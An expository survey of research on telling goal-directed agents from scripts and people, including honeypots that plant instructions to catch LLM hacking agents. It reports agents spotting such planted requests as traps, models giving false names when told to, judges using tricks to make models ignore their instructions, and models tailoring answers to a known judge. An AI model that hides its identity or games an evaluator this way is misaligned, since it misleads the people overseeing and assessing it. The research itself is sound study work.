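Success at a hard goal is stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than success at an easy one. MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of policies in a grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even perfect play scored lower, because more policies would have done well by chance.

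MEG can't distinguish a bargaining partner from a script, though. A script that always undercuts by a penny would score highly for the goal of being the cheapest seller at the highest possible price, because that goal predicts each price until the script reaches its floor. The choice of goal also matters, because any predictable system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For that reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. An observer also can't compute MEG from a record of past behaviour alone, because it has to be able to run other policies in the same environment, which an AI can rarely do with a real market.

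*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways a policy could have arisen. It could have been chosen at random, or it could have been found by choosing a random reward and looking for a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is under the second method relative to the first. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate this ratio in randomly generated problems with ten states. The best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often.

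### Tests on a language model

A system that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be unable to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by testing whether language models use the abilities they have. Psychologists run a similar test on people by giving them anagrams, some of them impossible, and measuring how long they keep trying.

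*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from inside the model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a complete text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to full mazes, and the model tried each ten times.

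The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that collecting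 keys was one of the model's goals.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best kind of probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their real positions but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing its goal sensibly but with a mistaken picture of the grid.

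This is suggestive, but some of the matches could be luck, because the model had only four moves to choose from and often more than one was right. Its moves also fitted the real map slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. When Arghal and colleagues edited the model's activity in a single layer, its moves didn't change, so they haven't shown that the map the probes reconstructed was guiding those moves.

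The probes also found some signs of planning. They predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after it had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted all of its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activity recorded before it started reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's choices how much it values different outcomes, to estimate the value the model put on each position. They then used these values to predict moves they had left out of the estimate. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time when the researchers described each position by the model's internal activity before reasoning, and 45.2%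 when they used its activity afterwards, so most predictions were wrong in both cases.

In three of the failures examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. Someone watching only the moves would probably have concluded that it didn't know about the wall. An outside observer often can't tell whether a counterpart has a false belief, wants something unusual, or knows what to do and fails to do it.

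### What if the counterpart makes systematic mistakes?

Inverse planning and the agents-and-devices calculation both treat an agent's mistakes as random slips, but people also make systematic ones, such as planning too few steps ahead. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing what kind of mistakes to expect.

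They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The observer knows the agent's complete policy π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, so the observer can't rule out any goal at all. Three strange pairs always fit:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever it wants.
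- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it does take, and always takes the best one.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the worst one.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, these pairs of wants and planner are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible description of a person's wants and biases would be longer. Even if an observer found that description, reversing both the wants and the planner would give an equally good explanation of about the same length. For example, someone who wants to sell posters and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid selling them and is fairly bad at that.

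This is a serious problem for an AI trying to help someone, because it could end up working for the opposite of what they want. It is less serious for a negotiator, because the two poster sellers would accept and refuse the same offers, so an AI could deal with either without knowing which it had met. The difference would matter if a deal changed how well the counterpart made decisions. For example, good business advice would help the seller who wants sales to sell more, but it would help the one who wants fewer sales to sell less.

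People judge what others want and when they have made mistakes every day, and they often agree in these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An AI negotiating with a shop can make such assumptions too, for example that the owner would prefer more money to less.

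### What if conditions change?

Even a perfectly rational counterpart can be unpredictable in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can infer about an agent that makes the best choice according to its own model of the world. The observer knows the agent's goal and has seen the results of each choice under the old conditions.

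In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. About 40% of patients have good blood pressure. In that group, A helps half the patients and B helps all of them. Among the rest, each treatment helps a third. Both the AI and the observer know all of this. Then doctors start giving every patient a drug that makes their blood pressure good.

The old results don't establish that B is now better for everyone, because patients who naturally have good blood pressure may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that fit the old results perfectly. In one, A would help 20% of patients on the new drug and B would help 80%. In the other, A would help 80% and B only 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so it can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

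Their theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a choice. In the simplest case, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A only if

P(new condition held and B succeeded) + P(new condition held and A failed) > 1,

where each probability comes from the old cases that received that treatment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. Neither term can be larger than the share of old cases in which the new condition already held. So if the choice of treatment doesn't affect that share, the condition must have held in more than half the old cases before the observer can rule anything out. If the AI knows that something has changed but nobody has specified how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

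By this standard, the café's two early payments would not guarantee what the supplier would do with a year's payment. To rely on them, the café's AI would also have to assume, for example, that the supplier had no unusual reason to deliver those two times.

Records from several environments narrow the range of possible behaviour, especially if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more optimistic result for an observer who can choose the agent's goals. If the agent succeeds often enough at goals that take many steps, the observer can recover its model of the world from its choices, and can make the recovered model as accurate as they like by setting longer goals. A negotiator can seldom choose the goals of a stranger's system, but can often change the conditions and watch how it responds.

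## What does acting on the counterpart reveal that watching does not?

After forty punctual deliveries, the café's AI still can't tell whether its supplier wants to keep the café as a customer, wants only the next payment, or is a script. It could learn more by deliberately paying early for one small order and seeing whether the coffee still comes. An action like this, which an AI takes in order to learn what a counterpart is from how it responds, is a probe. (Researchers use the same word for the small networks they train on a model's internal activity, which are something else.)

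The simplest probes test whether the counterpart responds to the AI at all. More advanced probes test whether it would act differently if its actions had different results, which comes closer to detecting goals.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also stops water well, but it wouldn't change if somebody widened the pipe.

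The rock is a problem for methods that use only a record of what a system actually did. Kenton and colleagues object that one such method, Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, could misclassify the rock as an agent. They add that the method can't work when a system makes a single choice between two options, because a record that short can't be compressed any further.

Their own example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice.

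An observer who sees the mouse go right every time can't tell whether it wants the cheese or always turns right. To find out, the observer could move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has learned about the change. If the observer instead left the cheese where it was and made the floor so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that wants cheese should also head left, so that it usually slides to the right. A mouse that always turns right would keep turning right in both cases.

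This method can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse cares about the ice only because the mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the observer handed out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse stood, the mouse would no longer have a reason to adapt to the ice. If the mouse's choice of direction had no effect on anything, it would have no reason to adapt to any change.

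The café's AI can apply the same idea to its supplier. When the café pays on delivery, the supplier gets paid for bringing the coffee and also keeps the café as a customer. If the café pays in advance, the supplier already has the money, so delivering only helps it keep the customer. If the prepaid order is also the last from a branch that is about to close, and the café tells the supplier so, delivering brings neither benefit.

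| What the supplier is | Payment on delivery | Payment in advance, more orders to come | Payment in advance, last order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep the café as a customer | Delivers | Delivers | May not deliver |
| Wants only the next payment | Delivers | May not deliver | May not deliver |
| Script that sends a van for every order form | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |

The forty orders all belong in the "payment on delivery" column, where the three explanations predict the same result. An honest supplier would deliver in all three cases because it had promised to, so these tests can't distinguish it from the script. The AI could add a request to the order for the driver to leave the coffee next door. A script that reads only a quantity and an address would ignore that request.

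If a counterpart does adapt, the point at which it switches shows how it weighs its options. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt use this by varying the mix of two conditions to find where the agent's best choice changes. Suppose a supplier has to pack goods before it knows whether they will travel by road or by sea. A crate costs £3 more than cardboard and is worth having only at sea. The buyer tells the supplier how likely each order is to go by sea, and the supplier switches to crates when the chance reaches 25%. At that point the two kinds of packing must be equally good, so 0.25 × (the net saving from a crate at sea) = 0.75 × £3. The supplier therefore expects a crate to save it £9 on a sea journey, after paying for the crate. The buyer could not have worked this out by watching cardboard boxes arrive by road.

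All these tests depend on the counterpart knowing that something has changed. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a lasting change, which the mouse can learn about over repeated trials, from a change to one trial, which it has no chance to adapt to. If a supplier doesn't react to a single odd order, it may not have noticed.

The tests also depend on what the observer includes in its model. If the real goal is missing, whatever leads to it will look like the goal. For example, a supplier may insist on payment by Friday because its rent is due on Saturday. A buyer who doesn't know about the rent will conclude that the Friday deadline itself matters to the supplier, and may not think of offering a loan.

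### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on a heater whenever the room is colder than that. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it blows cold air. At 18 degrees the thermostat turns it on, and the room keeps getting colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat isn't an agent, because its rule stayed the same when its action began to have the opposite effect.

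If the thermostat's designers had known about the rewiring, though, they would probably have built it to turn the unit on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by trial and error the same way, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished program usually keeps following the policy it has.

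Many AI agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their weights don't change after training either, but one may change its plan at once if a user tells it that the heater now cools. Kenton and colleagues describe people in a similar way, as usually adapting once someone explains what their actions will do.

As with a pricing script, an offer has to go to whoever sets the thermostat's rule. For example, a large customer might persuade the manufacturer to change the next model. An agreement with a designer covers everything the device will do under the agreed rule, and it takes effect only when somebody installs the change. The two sides should therefore think about unusual cases in advance, as Trod and GB eye did when they made an exception for third sellers with lower prices.

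How quickly a counterpart adapts is also a clue. Suppose the poster shop's rival keeps undercutting by a penny for three weeks after this stops winning it sales, then changes its rule on a Monday morning. Somebody has probably looked at the results, and that person may be worth writing to.

But it doesn't follow that anyone can change the device now. The designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, but they may since have gone. In that case, the device will still show signs of their goals even though nobody is left to accept an offer.

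### Is anybody answering?

An AI needs some control over the surroundings to change what a counterpart's actions achieve. When it has only just met the counterpart, it may first have to find out whether the counterpart is responding to it at all. Psychologists use the term contingency when one party's behaviour depends on what the other has just done.

In 1986 John Watson and Javier Movellan put 10-month-old babies in front of a robot with a box for a head. For some babies, the robot responded to what they did. Each of the others saw a replay of the robot's behaviour with a baby from the first group, so it got the same lights, sounds and turns, but not in response to its own behaviour. The babies with the responsive robot made five times as many sounds, and they looked where the robot turned. One of them, Baby-9, called out, waited several seconds, and called out again, as if checking whether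 the robot was listening.

Movellan, in *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, worked out the best way to find out. He imagined a simple robot that can make a sound and detect whether there is any sound in the room. Time passes in steps of 0.8 seconds. If a person is responding, they usually do so between one and three steps after the robot's call, so these steps form a reply window. The robot compares two hypotheses:

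- Nobody is responding, so sounds are equally likely inside and outside the reply window.
- Somebody is responding, so the two rates can differ.

The robot doesn't know any of these rates in advance, and begins by treating every value as equally likely. Suppose it has counted a steps with sound and b silent steps inside reply windows, and c steps with sound and d silent steps outside them. The evidence for a responsive party is then

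L = F(a, b) × F(c, d) / F(a + c, b + d), where F(x, y) = x! y! / (x + y + 1)!

and Bayes' rule gives

odds that somebody is responding = L × starting odds.

For example, the robot might call once, hear sound in two of the three steps in the reply window, and then hear nothing for four steps. L is then 2.8, which is weak evidence. If this happens after each of four calls, L is about 824, and a robot that began with a 1% belief that anyone was responding would now be about 89% sure.

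If the robot never calls, a and b stay at zero and L is always 1, however long it listens. L is also 1 if the robot calls so often that it never hears the room outside a reply window. The robot has to call at some times and stay quiet at others, because only the difference between what it hears inside and outside reply windows is informative.

Movellan's robot chooses when to call by trying to reduce its uncertainty, which he measures as entropy:

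H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − p),

where p is the probability that somebody is responding. H is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. The robot has to plan ahead, because at the moment it calls it hears only itself. If it cared only about what it would learn in the next step, it would never make a sound.

Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Detecting contingencies*, found a simple rule for when a robot should call out that matched the best possible timing in 98.5% of situations. The robot waits until the reply window has passed. It then calls only if it is over nine times as uncertain about the rate of sounds inside reply windows as about the rate outside them, after adjusting for how many steps of each kind it has heard. Calling delays learning more than staying silent does, because the robot learns nothing while it hears its own voice and can't study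 the background until the reply window closes.

In a 43-second simulation with a responsive partner, Movellan's controller called six times, on average 5.92 seconds apart. Baby-9 called seven times in 43 seconds, on average 5.83 seconds apart. The controller's estimated probability that somebody was responding started at 1% and passed 50% by the fourth response, about 30 seconds in. Most people who watch the video of Baby-9 think that by about then the baby had realized somebody was responding. This close match is weak evidence that babies time their calls this way, because it comes from one especially impressive baby, whose calls were 3.6 to 10.3 seconds apart.

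Movellan also ran the controller on a humanoid robot. According to Butko and Movellan, it could reliably tell within three or four calls whether somebody in an ordinary office was responding, and needed a few more in a crowded conference room. They give no error rates, but the result is plausible because the method doesn't rely on words, faces or any idea of what a person is.

The AI needs to know roughly how long a reply takes. Movellan estimated this from four people who talked back to an artificial character, but an AI that has never met its counterpart may not know whether to expect an answer in a millisecond or a week. If it assumes replies come within a minute and the counterpart's owner checks messages every Monday, it will count the owner's answers as background noise.

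### When two parties are looking for each other

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart tested how people recognise each other with almost no information, in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Two blindfolded people in separate rooms each moved a cursor along the same invisible line, whose ends joined to make a loop. A device tapped a person's finger whenever their cursor crossed something. There were three things to find, and all of them felt the same:

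- the other person's cursor, in which case both people felt a tap
- a fixed object
- a lure that stayed at a constant distance from the other person's cursor and copied its every movement, but felt nothing itself.

Participants in the ten pairs had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) gives the results in detail.

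| | Partner | Lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all taps | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Clicks relative to taps | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were right because people met their partner more than three times as often as the lure. After a given tap, they were at least as likely to click for the lure as for their partner. They could tell that something was moving but not whether it was responding.

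The partners met so often because somebody who feels a tap tends to turn back to find what caused it. When two people cross, both feel a tap and turn back, so they cross again and may keep going back and forth around the same spot. When somebody crosses the lure, only they turn back, because the partner has felt nothing and moves on, taking the lure along. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the partner to making eye contact, and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

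Researchers disagree about what to conclude. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) describes one camp that credits the interaction, since neither person could recognise the other alone. The other camp replies that each person still made their own judgement, and the interaction only changed what they came across. Both views imply that an AI looking for a counterpart should go back to wherever it last got a response, and give more weight to lasting contact than to any single event. This works only if the counterpart is searching too, because a person busy with something else will seem just like the lure.

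People can learn to recognise the partner if the task gives them more help. Lenay and Stewart repeated the experiment with a different sound for each object, such as a car horn or a bicycle bell, and asked 20 people to match each sound to its object. In the first session 65% got all three right, and by the fourth 85% did. They still couldn't recognise the partner from one crossing, but they could notice which sound kept coming back. Deschamps and colleagues describe another version in which pairs had to cooperate and could click only once per round. These pairs distinguished the partner from the lure, and the successful ones tended to take turns moving.

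### Live or recorded?

*A Minimal Turing Test* (Barone, Bedia and Gomila, 2020) simplified the task by giving people one counterpart at a time. In the first study, 70 people moved a cursor along a line in 30-second rounds and heard a sound each time they crossed the counterpart. The counterpart was a live person in another cubicle, a recording of somebody from an earlier session, or a program that swung back and forth steadily. After each round, participants answered "person" or "machine" and learned whether they were right. Barone and colleagues counted "machine" as the right answer for the recording because it couldn't respond.

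Participants completed three blocks of nine rounds. In the second block they could also see both cursors. The table shows how often they were right.

| Counterpart | Block 1: sound only | Block 2: sound and picture | Block 3: sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live person | 59% | 70% | 56% |
| Recorded person | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Oscillating program | 66% | 95% | 70% |

Participants called the recording a person in 68%, 72% and 60% of rounds, slightly more often than they called the live person one. They seem to have judged by how complicated the movement was, taking a regular rhythm as the sign of a machine and anything else as the sign of a person. When Barone and colleagues asked how they had decided, only 11% of the answers relied on reciprocity, meaning whether the other party reacted to them. Another 16% relied on it in part, and 73% mentioned other things, such as speed or the pattern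 of sounds.

This was partly because the recording did show a person's movements, so "person" was a reasonable answer to the question. The second study, with 48 people, removed this problem by leaving out the oscillating program and asking participants whether the other person was live or recorded, on a seven-point scale from completely sure of one to completely sure of the other. Participants no longer learned whether they were right, and each block now had six rounds.

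| Counterpart | Block 1: sound only | Block 2: sound and picture | Block 3: sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live person, all answers | 50% | 73% | 47% |
| Recorded person, all answers | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Live person, completely sure | 60% | 80% | 59% |
| Recorded person, completely sure | 51% | 63% | 53% |

This time 65% of the accounts relied on reciprocity, 25% relied on it partly and 10% didn't. Yet with sound alone, participants did no better than chance, even when they were completely sure. With the picture, they recognised the live person well above chance, but they recognised the recording only in the rounds where they were completely sure, and that result was of borderline statistical significance.

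Looking for reciprocity was therefore not enough. Barone and colleagues suggest that some participants created the illusion of a response themselves. Someone who turns back at every crossing will often cross the recording again, which can feel as if the recording had turned back too. The recordings also came from sessions in which two people had found each other, so they contained the back-and-forth movements of a real meeting.

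An AI can avoid this mistake by choosing its actions at random, because a recording can't depend on coin tosses that happen after it was made. Suppose the poster shop's AI tosses a coin every hour for ten hours, moving its price by 20p after heads and doing nothing after tails. If the rival changes its price within a minute of every head and never after a tail, it is almost certainly responding. A rival following its own timetable would match the coin by luck only once in 1,024 times. The AI should also count only what the rival does, and leave out anything that the AI's own next move helped to cause.

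### A response is not a goal

The poster shop's rival would easily pass this test even if it were only a script that undercuts the shop's price by a penny. Like a vending machine, the script would respond to a signal without wanting anything.

Babies make the same mistake. In an experiment that Watson published in 1972, two-month-olds could turn a mobile above their cots by moving their heads. After four days of short sessions, they had learned to do this and were smiling and cooing at the mobile. Watson thought that babies use responsiveness to identify their caregivers. If so, a mobile that responds to their movements meets the same test. Baby-9 was right that the robot was responding to him, but the robot was still a device running a program.

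A counterpart can also have goals but fail to respond. The live people in Barone and colleagues' experiment were trying to interact, but would have seemed as unresponsive as a recording if they had taken off their headphones. An AI that gets no reply has learned that this signal didn't work through this channel in the time it waited.

To infer goals from responses, the AI has to change what the responses achieve, as Kenton and colleagues propose. The poster shop could match every price cut immediately, so that undercutting never wins the rival a sale. A seller who wants sales would then have a reason to try something else, such as free delivery, while a script would keep cutting by pennies until it reached its floor. But a determined seller might also keep cutting, hoping the shop would give up first, and an inattentive one might not check the sales figures until the end of the month. The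 shop would be selling posters at £6 during the test, so the test makes sense only if the result would change what the shop does next.

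## How are scripts, AI agents and people told apart in practice?

Testing a rival by matching its price cuts is slow and costs money. Websites and security teams usually want a quicker way to sort visitors into scripts, AI agents and people. An AI looking for a negotiating partner could borrow their methods, because people and AI agents can often discuss terms and scripts can't, but some methods that worked in 2024 are already failing.

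### A request and a stopwatch

In one simple test, the tester leaves a plain-language request where the counterpart will come across it, such as a request to type the answer to an easy question. A script can't interpret the request, so it carries on with its routine, but a language model or a person can follow it. The tester then uses the response time to tell models from people, since a person needs several seconds to read, think and type, while a model may need only one or two.

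| Counterpart | Does it act on the request? | How quickly does it respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Almost at once |
| AI agent | Often | Within a second or two |
| Person | Sometimes | After several seconds or more |

The tester needs both steps, because scripts are as fast as AI agents, and people can read as well as AI agents can.

Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used this test for the research organisation Palisade to look for AI agents among hackers. From 2024 they ran honeypots, decoy servers made deliberately easy to break into, at ten internet addresses in various countries. They planted requests in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some files. If a visitor complied, they asked it for its original instructions. In earlier trials, AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had typically replied within 1.7 seconds, so Reworr and Volkov used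 that as their threshold.

By January 2025, after about three months, the honeypots had logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, looked like the work of AI agents. That count could be too high or too low. One visitor that complied with the request often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. An AI agent that ignored the request would have looked like a script.

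### How the test has aged

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) told five newer models to attack a decoy server and tested them with planted requests for the attacker's model name. None of the 30 runs produced the true name. The agent recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it in all 21 runs that the researchers checked for this, and in 12 of those it decided that the server was a trap. The agents still sent something to the address in the request 27 times, such as an empty message or a placeholder, which an ordinary script would not have done. A planted request can therefore still separate counterparts that read it from scripts, but it may also warn the counterpart that it is being tested.

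Making the answer a condition of something the counterpart wants works better. When the decoy required a model name as a routine part of opening a connection, the agents gave the true one in 14 of 15 runs. The agents also had to write short work documents, such as a log entry, before the decoy would release any passwords. Pasquini and colleagues compared this writing with samples from 15 known models. They identified the right model in about 90% of runs by using the declared name where it was plausible and the writing style otherwise.

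When six models were told to give a false name, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, but the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The writing-style figures may overstate how well the method works, because across all 15 models it was right only about half the time. Still, a counterpart can change its name more easily than its writing style.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for defending a network against AI attackers. Most of them exploit weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory, rather than using planted instructions. One leaves bait designed for a language model, so that an attacker that takes it reveals that it is one. The defences protected all 11 practice machines in the study, though newer models may not share the weaknesses of those from 2025.

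Timing has also become a less reliable test. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, had people, scripts and AI agents shop on the same test website. The median gap between requests was 0.4 seconds for scripts, 0.6 for people and 3.2 for AI agents, probably because an agent has to wait for its model before each step. A long pause on this site therefore suggested an AI agent rather than a person. These gaps don't measure how long it takes to answer a question, so they don't show that the 1.7-second threshold was wrong in 2024. But a threshold from one task may be useless on another, and anyone can add a delay to a program.

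Timing is more informative when a task would take a person much longer than an AI agent. Xu and Li filled templates with randomly chosen facts to make reports of about 800 words, then asked a question about each report. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with median times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. A person would need a few minutes just to read a report. Two scripts that looked for keywords or fixed sentence patterns answered only 21% and 4% correctly.

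A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the counterpart is using a language model rather than the better of these scripts by 0.965/0.21, or about 4.6. Three correct answers in a row multiply the odds by about 97, if the script's lucky hits are independent. But a correct answer shows only that a model helped to produce it. As Xu and Li point out, a client could use a model to pass the test and a script for everything after that.

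### What a website can see without asking

A website can also identify visitors from the technical traces they leave. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent 12 automated tools, including six AI agents, to websites with various defences against bots. They recorded three kinds of evidence:

- the internet address that the visit came from
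- the opening message of the encrypted connection, which differs from one program to another
- details of the browser, such as its version, its screen size and the number of processor cores it reports.

They then trained a classifier to tell whether a visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool it was. The classifier did not cover the simplest tools, which don't run a full browser.

| Evidence used | Visits classified correctly |
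|---|---|
| Opening message | 45.4% |
| Internet address | 59.6% |
| Address and opening message | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

AI agents that ran in a company's data centre were easy to recognise. ChatGPT Agent always reported the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. An agent running on its user's computer was harder to recognise because it used the user's internet address and often sent the same opening message as the user's browser. Settings meant to hide an agent sometimes made it easier to spot. For example, one tool reported an older browser version but left the true version visible elsewhere.

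The 99.3% is probably too optimistic for visits from strangers, because all the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers and the classifier had trained on other visits by the same tools. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, when running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, were recognisable but still got past every defence in the study, including a puzzle meant to keep machines out.

Xu and Li tested a classifier that used 40 features of each visit, such as pointer movements and timing. Its average accuracy across four statistical methods was 95.8%. All four methods recognised every visit by a person, and every mistake confused a script with an AI agent. Two of the methods mistook about 13% of the script visits for visits by AI agents. The test was harder because the classifier hadn't seen the shopping tasks in training and some scripts used agents' own tools to pass as agents. The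 mistakes still matter to a negotiator, who could waste time making offers to a script.

Website operators can also design pages to bring out differences between scripts, AI agents and people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a test with two pages that look identical, but the button works on only one.

It is possible to identify the model behind an agent, but a classifier trained on one kind of agent software may not work on another. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of browser agents running 14 different models. Their classifier identified the model with an F1 score of up to 96%. (A high F1 score means that the classifier finds most of a model's visits and rarely attributes other models' visits to that model.) When the same models ran in different agent software, a classifier trained on the first software did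 little better than chance. It also couldn't reliably detect when a visitor was running a model absent from its training data. Random delays initially made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed visits largely restored its performance.

An AI that meets an unknown counterpart is likely to face both problems, because it won't have samples from every combination of model and software.

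### Does conversation give a machine away?

Talking to a counterpart is no longer a good way to find out whether it is a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked people to chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was which. They analysed 1,023 of these games. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of those games.

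The judges could distinguish some machines from people, since they picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human only 23% of the time. When GPT-4.5 was simply told to convince the judge, it was picked 36% of the time. How human a counterpart sounds therefore depends heavily on its principal's instructions. Timing the replies wouldn't have helped the judges, because Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' replies according to message length.

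Most judges relied on small talk, which came up in 61% of games. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Judges did best when they said something strange to test the other party's reaction, or used well-known tricks to make a model ignore its instructions. They were also more accurate when they judged a party to be human because it didn't know something, since a model has to hide knowledge that most people lack.

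### How well do models recognise each other?

An AI judging a counterpart may be a language model itself, so it might recognise another model's writing. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* with nine models from five families, such as GPT and Claude. One model wrote a text, and another had to pick the writer's family from a list. The texts included maths solutions, computer code, summaries, conversations, and answers to political and moral questions.

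Models did best at recognising text from their own family, and many correctly identified more than 90% of it. However, a model that named its own family every time would identify all of it. The F1 score accounts for this by also counting the texts the model wrongly attributes to its family. On the maths solutions, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognising GPT text. If a fifth of the texts were from GPT, a model that always answered "GPT" would score 0.33, so 0.37 is weak evidence of real recognition.

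The judges named the right model family 33.8% of the time for models released before the judges' own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time for newer ones. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. Choi and colleagues think judges recognise styles they saw in training, which would make the newest counterparts the hardest to identify.

Later studies of whether models can recognise their own text are no more encouraging. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did about as well as chance at picking a text's writer from ten candidates. Most were also less than 90% accurate at saying whether they had written a text themselves. If one text in ten was their own, they could have reached 90% by always saying no. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that seven of 25 models recognised their own messages. According to a review in *Emergent Introspective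 Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some earlier studies found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, while another found no consistent sign of it.

Pasquini and colleagues cite a classifier that could tell apart models from five companies with 97% accuracy, using only their responses. An AI that needs to know which model it is dealing with would do better to use a classifier trained for the job than to trust its own impression.

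### What changes when a model knows?

Choi and colleagues also measured the effect of telling models who they were dealing with. In one experiment, a model wrote guidance to help another solve maths problems. Knowing the solver's name raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the guidance was better structured, but made little difference to strong ones. In another, models wrote answers for another model to judge. Most won more often when they knew the judge's name, which suggests that they were tailoring their answers to that judge. In a third, knowing a model's name had no clear effect on how easy it was to get that model to break its safety rules.

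Telling a model only what kind of counterpart it has can also change its behaviour. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The models' level of cooperation changed significantly when they were told they were playing against themselves rather than another AI agent.

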